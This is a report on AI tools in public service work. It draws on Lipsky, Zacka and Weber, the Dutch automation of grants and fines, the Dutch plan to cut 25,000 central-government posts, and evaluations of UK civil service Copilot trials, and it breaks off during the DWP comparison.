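# Artificial intelligence in public services and the human purpose of public service work

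## What public service work is for and where AI enters it

Public service work is the part of government that people encounter. It includes paying benefits, assessing who needs care, teaching, policing, collecting fines and answering questions about all of these. Much of it is done by frontline workers, public employees such as social workers, jobcentre advisers and probation officers who deal directly with the public. Civil servants support them by drafting, filing, checking and planning. Governments are now giving both groups artificial intelligence (AI) tools, and some plan to cut jobs because of them.

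Whether that is a good trade depends on what the staff contribute beyond the paperwork. Scholars of government have disagreed about this for a century. Some hold that a good official attends closely to the person being served, while the sociologist Max Weber described an official whose merit lies in disregarding the person altogether. Both positions have evidence to support them, most of which predates AI tools.

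### One claim, from first contact to appeal

In the early 1960s, a Dutch student who wanted a grant dealt with an official at the State Student Grants Department. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reconstructs that official's work. The official had to establish whether the student was gifted enough and the family poor enough, which could mean estimating the income of a shopkeeper who kept no proper accounts. Officials mostly knew their applicants from year to year, and sometimes phoned the student or the dean to ask how the studies were going. The official settled the amount and a line chief signed the decision. Under later Dutch law, a citizen who disagrees with such a decision can object to the agency and then appeal to an administrative court without hiring a lawyer. An assessment for social care follows much the same steps: someone asks for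 help, a social worker visits and writes up what they found, the authority decides what to provide, and the family can contest the decision.

Public services can now use AI tools at each of these points. A chatbot or phone agent can take the first enquiry, which can increase or reduce the applicant's administrative burden, meaning the time, learning and stress involved in dealing with a public service. When an official interviews the applicant, or a social worker visits a home, an AI transcription tool can record and transcribe the meeting and draft the case record. Anyone who handles the case later will mostly know the person through that record.

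During the assessment, a decision-support system can give the official a score, flag or recommendation and leave the decision to them. An automated decision takes effect without a public employee judging the case. An office assistant is a generative AI tool, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, that drafts, summarises and searches for staff. It can write the letter that tells the applicant the outcome, or condense a long file for the manager who signs it. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software, with little instruction along the way, so one agent could fetch the income data, apply the rule and draft the letter. In human review, a person checks what any of these systems produced, either before it takes effect or on appeal.

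Ranking these tools from harmless help to full replacement is partly misleading. A summary that omits the one unusual fact in a file can decide a claim as firmly as a score does, and an official who relies on the summary will not know what is missing.

### Why rules never settle every case

The standard account of what frontline workers do is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). Lipsky grouped together teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and others who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning room to decide how a rule applies to a particular person. Police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook, and housing clerks decide whose application counts as an emergency. Lipsky argued that these decisions, together with the workers' routines and shortcuts, "effectively become the public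 policies they carry out".

Lipsky thought better rules could not replace workers' judgment in most of these jobs. Some situations are too complicated to script. No police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Others call for a response to the individual, as when a judge weighs an offender's circumstances or a teacher notices what one child can do. Adding rules can even give workers more discretion. In most American welfare departments, the regulations were so extensive and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest.

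Workers also find ways round rules that do constrain them. US Veterans Administration hospitals could treat outpatients only for tests and similar services before an expected admission. Doctors listed many patients under this exception, but few were ever admitted. When the administration allowed outpatient treatment, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Over the same period, the number of patients listed under the exception fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from that list to the new programme. It seems the doctors had been treating patients according to need all along by listing them for admissions they did not expect.

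Time also limits what frontline workers can do. Lipsky observed that a worker could probably respond flexibly to any single client, but not to all of them. A legal aid lawyer who pursues every avenue for one client has no time left for the next. Lipsky contrasts such workers with a drill sergeant, who gets results without knowing anything about the individual recruits. Frontline workers must respond to individuals while processing them in bulk, so they sort people into types, follow routines and ration their attention. Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that Lipsky traced discretion to this kind of coping rather than to officials' own values and preferences. If that is right, an AI tool that frees staff time addresses the cause of the problem, which is probably the best argument for such tools in the older literature. But Lipsky expected managers under budget pressure to choose more clients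 over better service, and new claimants to take up any spare capacity.

The shortage also affects the public. In one legal services programme that Lipsky cites, about 40 percent of eligible clients who got an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some clients' problems may have gone away, while other clients may have been unable to come or may have taken the wait as a sign that no help would follow. Some Boston housing inspectors phoned complainants when they were unlikely to be at home, or turned up late, and the inspectors could drop a case after three failed attempts. A chatbot that answers at midnight is an alternative to this kind of service at least as often as it is to an attentive caseworker with plenty of time.

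### Judgement and motivation

Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist, spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States that helped people apply for food stamps, public housing and aid with heating costs. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) describes how, on the first morning, Zacka had to tell a man with two screaming children that the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments. The man shouted back. Zacka felt an impulse to drop everything and help him, another to put him in his place, and a third to carry on as if nothing had happened. Zacka acted on the third, with the words "I'm just doing my job". That afternoon a case manager whose client had not turned up told Zacka to send over anyone without an appointment who seemed to need one, which gave a volunteer with a few hours' experience a say in who got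 help.

According to Zacka, public service work demands efficiency, fairness, responsiveness to the individual, and respect all at once. Workers rarely have the resources to meet all these demands, so over time many narrow the job to the part they can manage. Some become indifferent and fall back on procedure, some give most of their time to a few clients at the expense of the rest, and others focus on catching cheats. All of them may be hard-working and competent. The harm happens before they make any decision, because narrowing the job changes what they notice about the person at the desk.

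Rules help only up to a point, because an agency that writes down every answer in advance prejudges cases nobody has seen yet. Zacka's case managers compare each new case with familiar ones and look for the differences that matter, as a 2018 review in the LSE Review of Books explains, and colleagues with different dispositions hold one another to account. This is a reason to examine closely even AI tools that make no decisions, because software that sorts the queue or writes the summary changes what the worker notices.

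A separate literature covers why people take such jobs. Researchers use the term "public service motivation" for the wish to help others and serve the public as a reason for taking and doing public work. In 1990, James Perry and Lois Wise defined it as some people's disposition to respond to "motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions and organizations", a definition that Wright and Grant (2010) place at the core of the theory. Perry and Wise divided these motives into rational ones (making policy can be exciting), norm-based ones and affective ones.

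If the theory holds, a job that no longer involves helping people should attract and keep fewer of these people. There is little evidence for this. Wright and Grant list both the origins of the motivation and its effect on job performance among the gaps in the research. Lipsky raises a more practical concern. He writes that people often enter frontline jobs with some commitment to service, but large caseloads undermine it, and some of them burn out or leave early. This happened without AI, so a tool that reduced the workload could help as easily as harm.

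### The case for the impersonal official

Weber (1864–1920) described the opposing ideal. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise it as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound, impersonal and meritocratic body of public servants. In Weber's *Bureaucracy* (English edition, 1968), the official works by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". Weber called the perfected form "dehumanized", by which he meant that it removes love, hatred and every other personal feeling from official business.

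Weber was comparing the official with the lord of an older order, who helped people out of sympathy, favour or gratitude and could refuse them for equally personal reasons. Impersonality now sounds like a fault, but it protects claimants from that kind of discretion. Under calculable rules, they do not need to be likeable, know anybody or belong to the right group. Weber also credited bureaucracy with speed, precision and knowledge of the files, and with a settled right of appeal from a lower office to a higher one.

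The record of the more personal alternative supports Weber more than its defenders might like. The Dutch grant officials who phoned students to ask about their progress also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

In a worse case, Boston's housing authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, adopted a rule in December 1968 to take choice away from staff. Staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and had to move anyone who refused to the bottom of the list. The rule failed. By Lipsky's account, many staff were particularly concerned for elderly, poor white tenants, their traditional clientele, and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies.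 Other applicants' files went missing. Managers hid vacancies from the central office, or showed unwanted applicants only unattractive or unsafe flats. Staff discriminated by being responsive to the people they cared about.

Human contact and equal treatment can conflict even when everyone means well. Zacka's summary of his book (2018) gives the example of a client who opens up about a sensitive personal problem while the waiting room is full. Each extra minute of listening leaves less time for the people waiting. Police officials have similarly resisted giving officers a regular neighbourhood beat, fearing that the officers would become too involved with residents and treat people unequally.

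Bending a rule in the same way can also look like justice. A New York State law aimed at drug dealers imposed a mandatory life sentence, but it also applied to addicts who sold an occasional dose of methadone. The district attorney Richard Kuh began charging such people with lesser offences. Kuh and the Boston clerks both used discretion to defeat a rule they disliked. No general rule separates the two cases in advance, which is roughly Zacka's point about judgement.

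Weber also saw drawbacks in rule-bound administration. Demands for justice in a particular case "unavoidably collide" with it, and formal equality before the law does little for people without property, who want officials to even out their chances in life.

### How decisions moved from the counter to the software designer

The Dutch grants office went on to build something close to Weber's ideal in software. It brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store student data and print decisions. Bovens and Zouridis describe how automating each step required the agency to standardise the step before it. Printed decisions needed fixed categories, which led to a standard assessment and then a standard form. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out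 the assessment in great detail, and staff who typed in forms replaced the officers who had judged them. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy, to distinguish it from Lipsky's street-level kind. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, applicants enter their own data, agencies share records, and software handles routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design and maintain systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections. The Netherlands began automating speeding fines in this way in 1990. Cameras photographed the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine when a road sign had been missing. At first the penalty notice did not carry the agency's telephone number.

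Both agencies still relied on discretion, but different people exercised it. The people who turn a statute into software must decide what a vague term means and which databases to link. The designers of the student finance system made one such choice about travel expenses, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects every applicant it covers, while a prejudiced clerk harms only the people in one queue, but an agency can also correct the misreading for all applicants at once.

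The change mostly made decisions fairer. Bovens and Zouridis write that the expert system "will not look out the window" to see who came by car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This was an early example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

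The record on service was poorer. Students complained in large numbers, staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work, and by the mid-1990s even management thought that the focus on forms had harmed the service. Software that cannot take a relevant fact into account is also arbitrary, through rigidity rather than prejudice. Bovens and Zouridis therefore proposed hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the program does not cover, and public access to the decision trees.

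They limited their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and noted that laws with an if/then structure are by far the easiest to automate. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Those limits came partly from the software of the time, which needed information in fixed fields. Generative AI works on ordinary language, so it can process a rambling phone call, the notes of a home visit or a forty-page file. This has weakened the barrier that kept computing away from much of the work of Lipsky's teachers and social workers. The ratchet may not repeat itself, because an agency no longer has to standardise a case before software can handle it. But the agency may find it harder to state which rule the software applied, since a language model has no decision tree to publish.

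### Four tests

These accounts point to four things that a public service can lose when it adopts AI, which together are what this report means by the human purpose of public service work. The first is judgement of the individual case. In Lipsky's and Zacka's accounts, rules leave gaps, and somebody has to see what is unusual about a person. The second is human contact where it matters, which also comes from Lipsky and Zacka, though Weber warns that contact that only some people receive becomes favouritism. The third is a person who answers for the decision. This need follows from Weber's chain of appeals and from the Dutch agencies, where authority passed to designers whom no applicant would ever meet. The fourth is staff with the skill and motivation to serve, on whom the other three depend. Perry and Wise's theory has gaps, but it is a reason to count motivation alongside skill.

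| Test | Sign that a service has kept it | Sign that a service has lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the individual case | Staff depart from the software's output when the facts call for it, and have the time and authority to do so | Unusual facts have no place in the record, or staff approve nearly everything, errors included |
| Human contact where it matters | People in difficulty can reach someone who knows or hears their situation, without a long wait | Depersonalisation: the service handles people as cases of a type, and they find it harder to reach such a person |
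| A person who answers for the decision | An identifiable official can explain the reasons and change the outcome | Staff can only repeat what the system produced, and nobody with authority looks again on appeal |
| Skilled and motivated staff | Experienced staff can still do the task unaided, newcomers learn it, and people who want to serve stay | Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task that exercised it, or departures by staff who miss the helping |

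These are working criteria, and none of the writers cited above proposed them as a set. The fair comparison is with the service as it ran before the tool arrived, including its queues and favouritism. The criteria matter more for some tasks than for others. If the tax office already knows a student's income and the grant can be calculated from it, the student loses very little when software makes the payment, and saves an afternoon of forms. Weber's standard still applies to every task. If more discretion again lets an official dock a girl's grant because she can sew, that counts against the service, however personal it has become.

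Some signs are hard to interpret from a single figure. For example, if staff almost never go against the software's advice, the system may be accurate or the staff may have stopped checking. The only way to find out is to examine the cases they approved.

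## What governments plan and how job cuts are tied to AI

When an AI tool saves officials time, they can spend it with the people who are waiting, their office can take on more cases, or the government can cut its payroll. Governments are choosing differently among these options, before they know how much time the tools will save.

### France, Britain and the United States

In June 2026, the French government said it was giving all public sector workers a conversational AI assistant, after a ten-month trial in which participants wrote and summarised documents somewhat faster. It has also ruled out any AI that would replace civil servants or make the public's dealings with the state less human, according to *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times.

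This promise is firmer about jobs than about contact between staff and citizens, and even on jobs it leaves room for cuts. If a clerk retires and the office leaves the post empty because the AI assistant has made the other clerks faster, the government could still say that AI had replaced nobody. Managers who keep every post can also use the saved time to process more files, so citizens get quicker letters but no more attention from staff.

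Britain's plans start from an estimate, published in the government's January 2025 blueprint for digital government, that fully digitising public services would bring £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. As prime minister, Keir Starmer then set a rule that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI could do as well. The rule makes sense for a clerk who retypes figures from one system into another, but it is harder to apply to a social worker, who might take notes and notice an empty fridge during the same home visit. The rule also does not specify what officials should do instead.

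Practice has lagged behind the rule. Until the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, intervened in October 2026, official guidance told civil servants to use AI only when they needed it, to limit the environmental impact. The Environment Department's guidance still referred to Google Bard, a brand that Google dropped almost three years ago. That same month the Treasury set out £16 billion of efficiencies and savings. The Straits Times reports that the Treasury mentioned AI in places but gave no figure for it. If the government expected to save a large part of £45 billion soon, it would presumably have included some of that in its figures.

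British officials also have reason to wonder how long any promise about their jobs would last. The civil service has grown by more than a third in a decade, to over 500,000 people. The opposition Conservatives promise to reverse the increase and Reform UK has pledged to go further, so even if one government used the time saved by AI to improve services, the next could use it to cut jobs.

In *REWIRING THE STATE AND THE FUTURE CIVIL SERVICE*, a lecture she gave as Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, Dame Antonia Romeo (2026) argued for change with a story from her second day in government, in 2000. The facilities team apologised for mistaking her grade, and by evening they had swapped the six chairs with arms in her office for four chairs without arms. Nobody would miss such work, and critics of cuts should concede that large organisations contain a good deal of it.

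Romeo said the civil service of tomorrow "must look very different" but must keep its code's values of impartiality, objectivity, honesty and integrity. Impartiality and objectivity are close to what Weber asked of an official, and neither requires a person to serve the public face to face. A reform could respect the whole code and still leave claimants unable to reach anyone who knows their case. Romeo also recalled the Carltona principle, from a 1943 Court of Appeal case, under which an official's decision counts as the minister's. The principle gives the public someone who answers for a decision, but only if an official made it.

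Bloomberg calculated that a cut on the Dutch scale would mean about 150,000 American federal jobs, roughly half the number of employees who had already left in 2025 after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency set out to reshape the workforce. Kram and Box (2026), in *Waarom bezuinigingen op ambtenaren veel geld kosten*, a newsletter post hostile to the Dutch plan, argue that the American cuts proved hugely expensive, and use the tax agency as their example. Losing tax staff could plausibly be expensive, because auditors who leave no longer recover any tax. But the departures followed a political drive for a smaller workforce, so they show how fast a state can lose people but are poor evidence on whether AI can do their work.

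### The Dutch plan

The Netherlands has tied the most definite number of job cuts to AI, though the link is looser than headlines about an "AI-led overhaul" suggest. On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the state secretary for making government more effective, wrote to parliament that central government would need about 25,000 fewer full-time equivalents by 2035. A full-time equivalent is the working hours of one full-time employee, which lets planners convert saved hours into posts. In the letter, *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), the government promises to make the state simpler, smarter and smaller.

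The Dutch government wants to save €901 million in 2027, rising to €3.49 billion a year by 2035, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026). The estimated cut of 25,000 full-time equivalents is 15.6 percent of the 160,016 in central government at the end of 2025. The job estimate is less exact than the savings target, because the number of posts cut will depend partly on their pay bands. This suggests that officials started with the savings target and converted it into jobs, rather than finding 25,000 jobs' worth of work that software can take over.

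The Dutch government has not assigned any number of the lost posts to AI. *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it will set out its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027. The measures it has already named are mostly older ones: standardising IT systems, purchasing jointly, selling surplus buildings, providing one desk for every two employees, reducing the number of advisory bodies, and scrapping or simplifying at least 500 rules a year. Van der Burg did cite AI as a reason for the cuts, pointing to non-binding motions in which parliament called for a 20 percent rise in government productivity through AI (The Straits Times, *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul*, 2026).

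Much depends on those motions because efficiency gains cover only part of the planned cuts. In the government's own review, a general efficiency gain of at most 0.5 percent a year provides about a third of the savings. The other two thirds has to come from changing or ending things the state now does. Over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, a gain of half a percent a year compounds to around 4.4 percent, while the planned staff cut is 15.6 percent. Van der Burg admits that "some choices will have to be made" about what government does less of or stops doing (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI so government can cut*).

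The motions would close the gap on paper. If officials produced 20 percent more in the same hours and the workload stayed constant, the state would need a sixth fewer of them, or about 26,700 full-time equivalents, which is slightly more than the entire planned cut. The government could divide the saved time between the budget and the public, but even if AI delivered everything parliament has asked of it, the planned cut would leave almost none for longer appointments or shorter queues.

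There is still a serious case for the plan. In an interview with van Trigt, *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg* (2026), van der Burg said that the state is the biggest competitor for workers that other organisations need, and that public support for government is falling but people regain confidence when it delivers. On this account, reducing the number of officials is only a means of restoring trust. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, makes the related argument that AI can help states afford ageing populations and rising health and pension costs. Claimants also have little reason to regret that software has replaced a clerk if it pays them correctly and on time.

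Dutch staffing has also grown fast, by 41 percent between 2018 and 2025. But the Netherlands has 70.9 public employees per thousand inhabitants, against an EU average of 94, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). That count must include far more than central government, so it doesn't show whether the ministries are overstaffed, but it makes it less likely that the Dutch state as a whole is.

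### From a list of tasks to billions

Unlike the Dutch budget, estimates of what AI could save start with work and end with money. An analyst lists the tasks in each job, rates how far software could do each one, adds up the hours that staff would no longer need, and multiplies them by pay. The best-known example is a July 2024 report from the Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation that Blair set up. It estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 percent of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time.

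The two figures are consistent if all tasks take equal time and the tool halves the time spent on the 40 percent it can help with, saving a fifth of the total. In an office of 100 full-time staff, that is 20 full-time equivalents. At an assumed £50,000 each, the office appears to gain £1 million a year, though every step of this calculation can go wrong.

A task list includes only the work that somebody thought to write down. It will include recording a claimant's income, but probably not noticing that the claimant has stopped opening letters. Unlisted work has no hours recorded for it, so cutting it appears to do no harm. Task lists are therefore biased against the kind of attention that Zacka described, and rating the listed tasks more accurately would not correct that bias.

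The rating drew the most criticism because the institute used AI to do it. The objection is reasonable, since a language model working from a short description of a task has no information about the files, the office's computers, or how a mistake would harm the person affected. But a panel of human experts would also be guessing, and would take much longer. AI models are also far more capable now than in July 2024, so the 40 percent may well be too low as an estimate of what software can do. Whoever does the rating, the method lacks a check against offices that have used the tools.

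Such a check would pick up obstacles unrelated to the quality of the software. In February 2025, almost 10 percent of English health trusts had no electronic patient record, and an AI tool has little to summarise where the notes are on paper. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed 200 government uses of AI in 2025 and found that governments' use of AI "trails the private sector" and often stays at the pilot stage. It listed skills shortages, poor access to data, costs and old IT systems among the barriers. The Blair institute wrote that the speed of the gains is "within the government's gift to determine". That is true of buying licences, but replacing thirty-year-old databases takes longer, and the calculation should include the cost.

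If 40 people each save 12 minutes a day, they save eight hours in total, or one full-time equivalent. But none of their posts can be cut yet, because each person still has 97.5 percent of a job to do. To cut one, a manager has to reorganise the work so that 39 people can cover it, which is a separate project with its own costs.

Staff time saved by AI gives the treasury money to spend only when the payroll shrinks or the office avoids hiring someone, even though estimates multiply that time by pay and report it in pounds. The £45 billion estimate combines savings with productivity gains, and a productivity gain may be a shorter queue. A shorter queue is worth having, and perhaps worth more to the public than the cash, but a finance ministry cannot also deduct its value from next year's budget. The workload is also growing as officials speed up, because people are using AI to write more complaints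 and claims.

### Savings due before the tool works

Evidence of what particular tools save in particular offices should link the task estimates to the Dutch budget. But under its timetable, the Dutch government commits much of the money before that evidence exists.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | The cabinet sets up a commission to examine how central government works |
| October 2026 | The cabinet announces the cut of about 25,000 full-time equivalents |
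| December 2026 | Deadline for the commission's report |
| First quarter of 2027 | The cabinet is due to publish its goals and savings plans for AI |
| Spring 2027 | The cabinet is due to give details of the cuts in its budget update |
| 2027 | First savings due, €901 million |
| 2035 | Full savings due, €3.49 billion a year |

The commission was to begin with no outcome fixed beforehand, according to Security Management's *Kabinet stelt Commissie Toekomst Rijksdienst in*, but the cabinet named its number about two months before the commission's deadline. The savings for 2027 fall in the same year as the AI plan, so the plan's tools can hardly produce many of them. Van der Burg told van Trigt that government has to invest first and save afterwards, which is sensible but difficult to reconcile with saving €901 million in the first year.

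Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, told EenVandaag that it is wrong to start from an amount. Van der Meer would first go through each department and ask which staff arrived in the past six years, why, and what they achieved. Tom Lash, a journalist who covers government for De Correspondent, also complained in NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* that the cabinet takes the money away first and looks for efficiencies afterwards. Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026) reports that Mohammed Mohandis, of the PRO party, compared the letter to an empty shell in parliament.

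In the same debate, André Flach, of the Christian party SGP, asked why this attempt should succeed when earlier cabinets had also wanted cuts and staff numbers had risen from 139,000 in 2021 to 168,000. Arend Kisteman, of van der Burg's own party, the VVD, answered that this time there was a rock-hard target. His argument has some merit, because a ministry that has to look for efficiencies before anyone sets a target can always report that it found none, while a fixed sum forces it to search. Flach replied that writing down a number does not make anything happen.

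The Dutch record supports Flach's view. Staffing rose by 2 percent in 2025, even though the previous cabinet's savings target took effect that year. According to EconoTimes, the government's own review found that earlier digitisation and automation projects had not reduced staff and costs as expected. New responsibilities, extra capacity needs and the use of contractors had absorbed some of the gains. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, likewise notes that governments followed earlier cuts with more hiring. Some of the projects may still have worked as planned, in offices that ministers then gave more work.

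If the savings are due before the tool is ready, an agency's easiest move is to leave vacancies unfilled. It then has no control over which teams lose staff, and it still has the same cases to handle. When the tool arrives, the remaining staff have less time to learn it or check its output. The government seems aware of the risk. In the letter, it warned that staffing changes may affect the continuity of services, and said that faster departures must leave enough staff and comply with collective labour agreements. Unions could have considerable influence over the pace of departures. Across the 28 countries in OECD figures for 2024, an average of 41.3 percent of public sector workers belong to a union, compared with 10.1 percent in the private sector, though the Dutch rate may differ.

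The choice of supplier could delay the tools further. The government wants to use Dutch and European companies where it can, to avoid depending on technology from outside Europe. European developers build few of the leading models, so the government may have to accept weaker tools or wait for better ones. Keeping control over tax and benefit records may justify that, but it is another reason not to spend the savings yet.

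### Which posts would go

Police, defence and the courts are exempt because, according to Van der Burg, the core task of government is to provide security. The exemption is based on a ranking of public purposes and has little to do with which work AI can do. Police officers write many reports that an AI tool could draft, and some of the work in a benefits office is calming frightened people.

Most of the savings will fall on ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy. The tax office and the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, are already under strain, but Darroch reports that the cabinet is unlikely to spare them. Many organisations face cuts of roughly 20 percent, some around 45 percent, and one could face 60 percent. The largest cuts are partly due to temporary budgets ending. Saving a fifth of every employee's time would fall well short of covering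 the larger cuts, even if all the time saved were converted into job cuts.

Van der Burg gives the example of tax returns. Digital systems could check very many of them, so fewer people would have to. This work suits AI because the rules are mostly explicit, the data are already digital, and most taxpayers do not want to meet the person who reads their return. Van der Meer replied that much government work involves direct relations with citizens and businesses, where AI has proved difficult and the state needs people. Both can be right, because they are talking about different work. If a government decides how many posts to cut before it separates these two kinds of work, it may cut posts from both.

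The state secretary expects the biggest gain from simpler policy with fewer exceptions, according to Gemeente.nu's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). That could help claimants as well as the budget. People struggle with rules that contain exceptions to exceptions, and so do staff, as Lipsky found in American welfare departments. Renilde Huizenga, of the coalition party D66, argued that simpler procedures would make room for the *menselijke maat* (treating people on a human scale). But legislators often write an exception because a rule once treated somebody badly. If the state removes both the exception and the official who had time to notice an unusual case, the next such person has nobody to turn to. Simplification is much safer if someone can still depart from the simple rule, which is what Bovens and Zouridis wanted from their hardship clauses.

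In a parliamentary debate in early December, Jan Struijs, of the pensioners' party 50PLUS, wanted AI to lighten officials' workload. Mohandis and Stephan van Baarle, of the party DENK, agreed, as long as people's contact with government did not suffer, according to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026). Mohandis also asked what the state would stop doing with fewer staff. Van der Burg said that his main task was to save €3.5 billion. The savings target already has a figure for every year, but the condition about contact will have little effect unless someone measures it, for instance by how long callers wait to reach a person who can open their file.

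The Dutch cabinet has at least said that a smaller state should not have less of the core knowledge it needs. It wrote this in *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026), a letter it sent to parliament two and a half weeks before it announced the cuts. It also wants to depend less on outside contractors. To achieve both while some departments lose close to half their posts, managers would have to choose carefully who goes, and cutting posts by leaving vacancies unfilled gives them little choice.

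The plan would also save time on work that lets outsiders check the government. The cabinet carries out roughly 400 policy evaluations a year and wants to do far fewer. It also wants tighter rules on freedom of information requests, which van der Burg says are often too broad to answer. Evaluations and information requests are two of the main ways a journalist, a member of parliament or a claimant's lawyer could find out whether an agency that has lost a fifth of its staff still decides cases properly, though some evaluations surely go unread and some requests are unreasonable.

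## How much time office assistants save and where it goes

Between September 2024 and March 2025, several British departments tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel. The best-known result, a saving of 26 minutes a day per person, comes from the weakest trial. The better-designed trials found savings that were smaller or varied with the task. None of the trials measured whether the public benefited from the time saved.

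### Twenty-six minutes a day

The figure comes from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a report by the UK's Government Digital Service. The service arranged Copilot licences for 20,000 officials in 12 organisations for the last three months of 2024. Towards the end, it asked them how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, and 7,115 people replied by choosing a band, from under five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. Of the respondents, 17 percent noticed no clear saving and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

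To answer, officials had to estimate how long the day's emails and briefings would have taken without help. No group without Copilot answered the same questions, so there is no way to correct for guesses that are too high. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* gives two reasons the guesses might be too high, both from a separate trial of AI coding assistants among government developers. People may count the same minutes under two tasks, and they may be optimistic about the tool.

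The people who replied also used Copilot more than those who did not reply. About a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, but only 2 percent of respondents had never used it. If everyone who failed to reply had saved no time, the average over all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. The true figure is surely higher, but it depends heavily on the people who did not reply.

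A UK government press release presented the 26 minutes as nearly two weeks a year per person. Microsoft wrote that the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back. That figure is consistent with all 20,000 licence holders saving 13 days in a 230-day working year, although only 7,115 of them had answered the survey. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament called the methodology "robust". The survey was good enough to show that people liked the tool, since 82 percent did not want to go back to working without it, but the Government Digital Service was more careful about the minutes. It advised reading them alongside other research and admitted that it could not identify how people had spent the time saved.

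### What the trade department found

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment with 1,000 licences, but ran its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave about 70 percent of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November. For each use of Copilot, they wrote down how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. They also recorded whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

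Those last two questions changed the results a great deal. If an official spent half an hour making an image that nobody needed, the evaluators counted that time as lost. The average saving for a brainstorming task fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and for editing a document from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The saving for drafting fell least, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Multiplying each task's average by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a total saving of roughly 1,390 hours before correcting for unused output and extra work, and 600 after.

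The remaining 600 hours come to about 24 minutes a day for each person who kept a diary, which is close to the cross-government figure. But only 300 people returned usable diaries, and volunteers were about twice as likely to do so as staff given a licence at random. Microsoft's logs, which cover everyone, recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per person over 63 working days, or just over one a day. To save the average licence holder 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save about 23 minutes, which summarising a long report might do but rewording an email would not.

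The evaluators also watched 11 people carry out set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst, who didn't know which people had used Copilot, marked the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
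| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually skilled participant could account for any of these gaps, and the evaluators treated the test only as a supplement to the diaries. The test is still useful where its results contradict the diaries. In the diaries, people reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but in the observed sessions the people using it were slower and made more mistakes, which suggests that people can misjudge even whether the tool is helping them.

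The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive. Six colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in the people who had them. However, the evaluators had not made productivity a main aim and collected little data on it, so they could easily have missed a modest gain. In September 2025 the department was still working out whether the licences were worth the money, according to *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025).

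### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and runs Britain's jobcentres, was the first department to publish a comparison of Copilot users with a large group of non-users. It gave 3,549 staff Copilot licences between October 2024 and March 2025. DWP (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 of them with answers from 2,535 colleagues without one. The licences went to central office staff in areas such as policy, finance and digital, and none went to jobcentre staff, so the trial provides no evidence about meetings with claimants.

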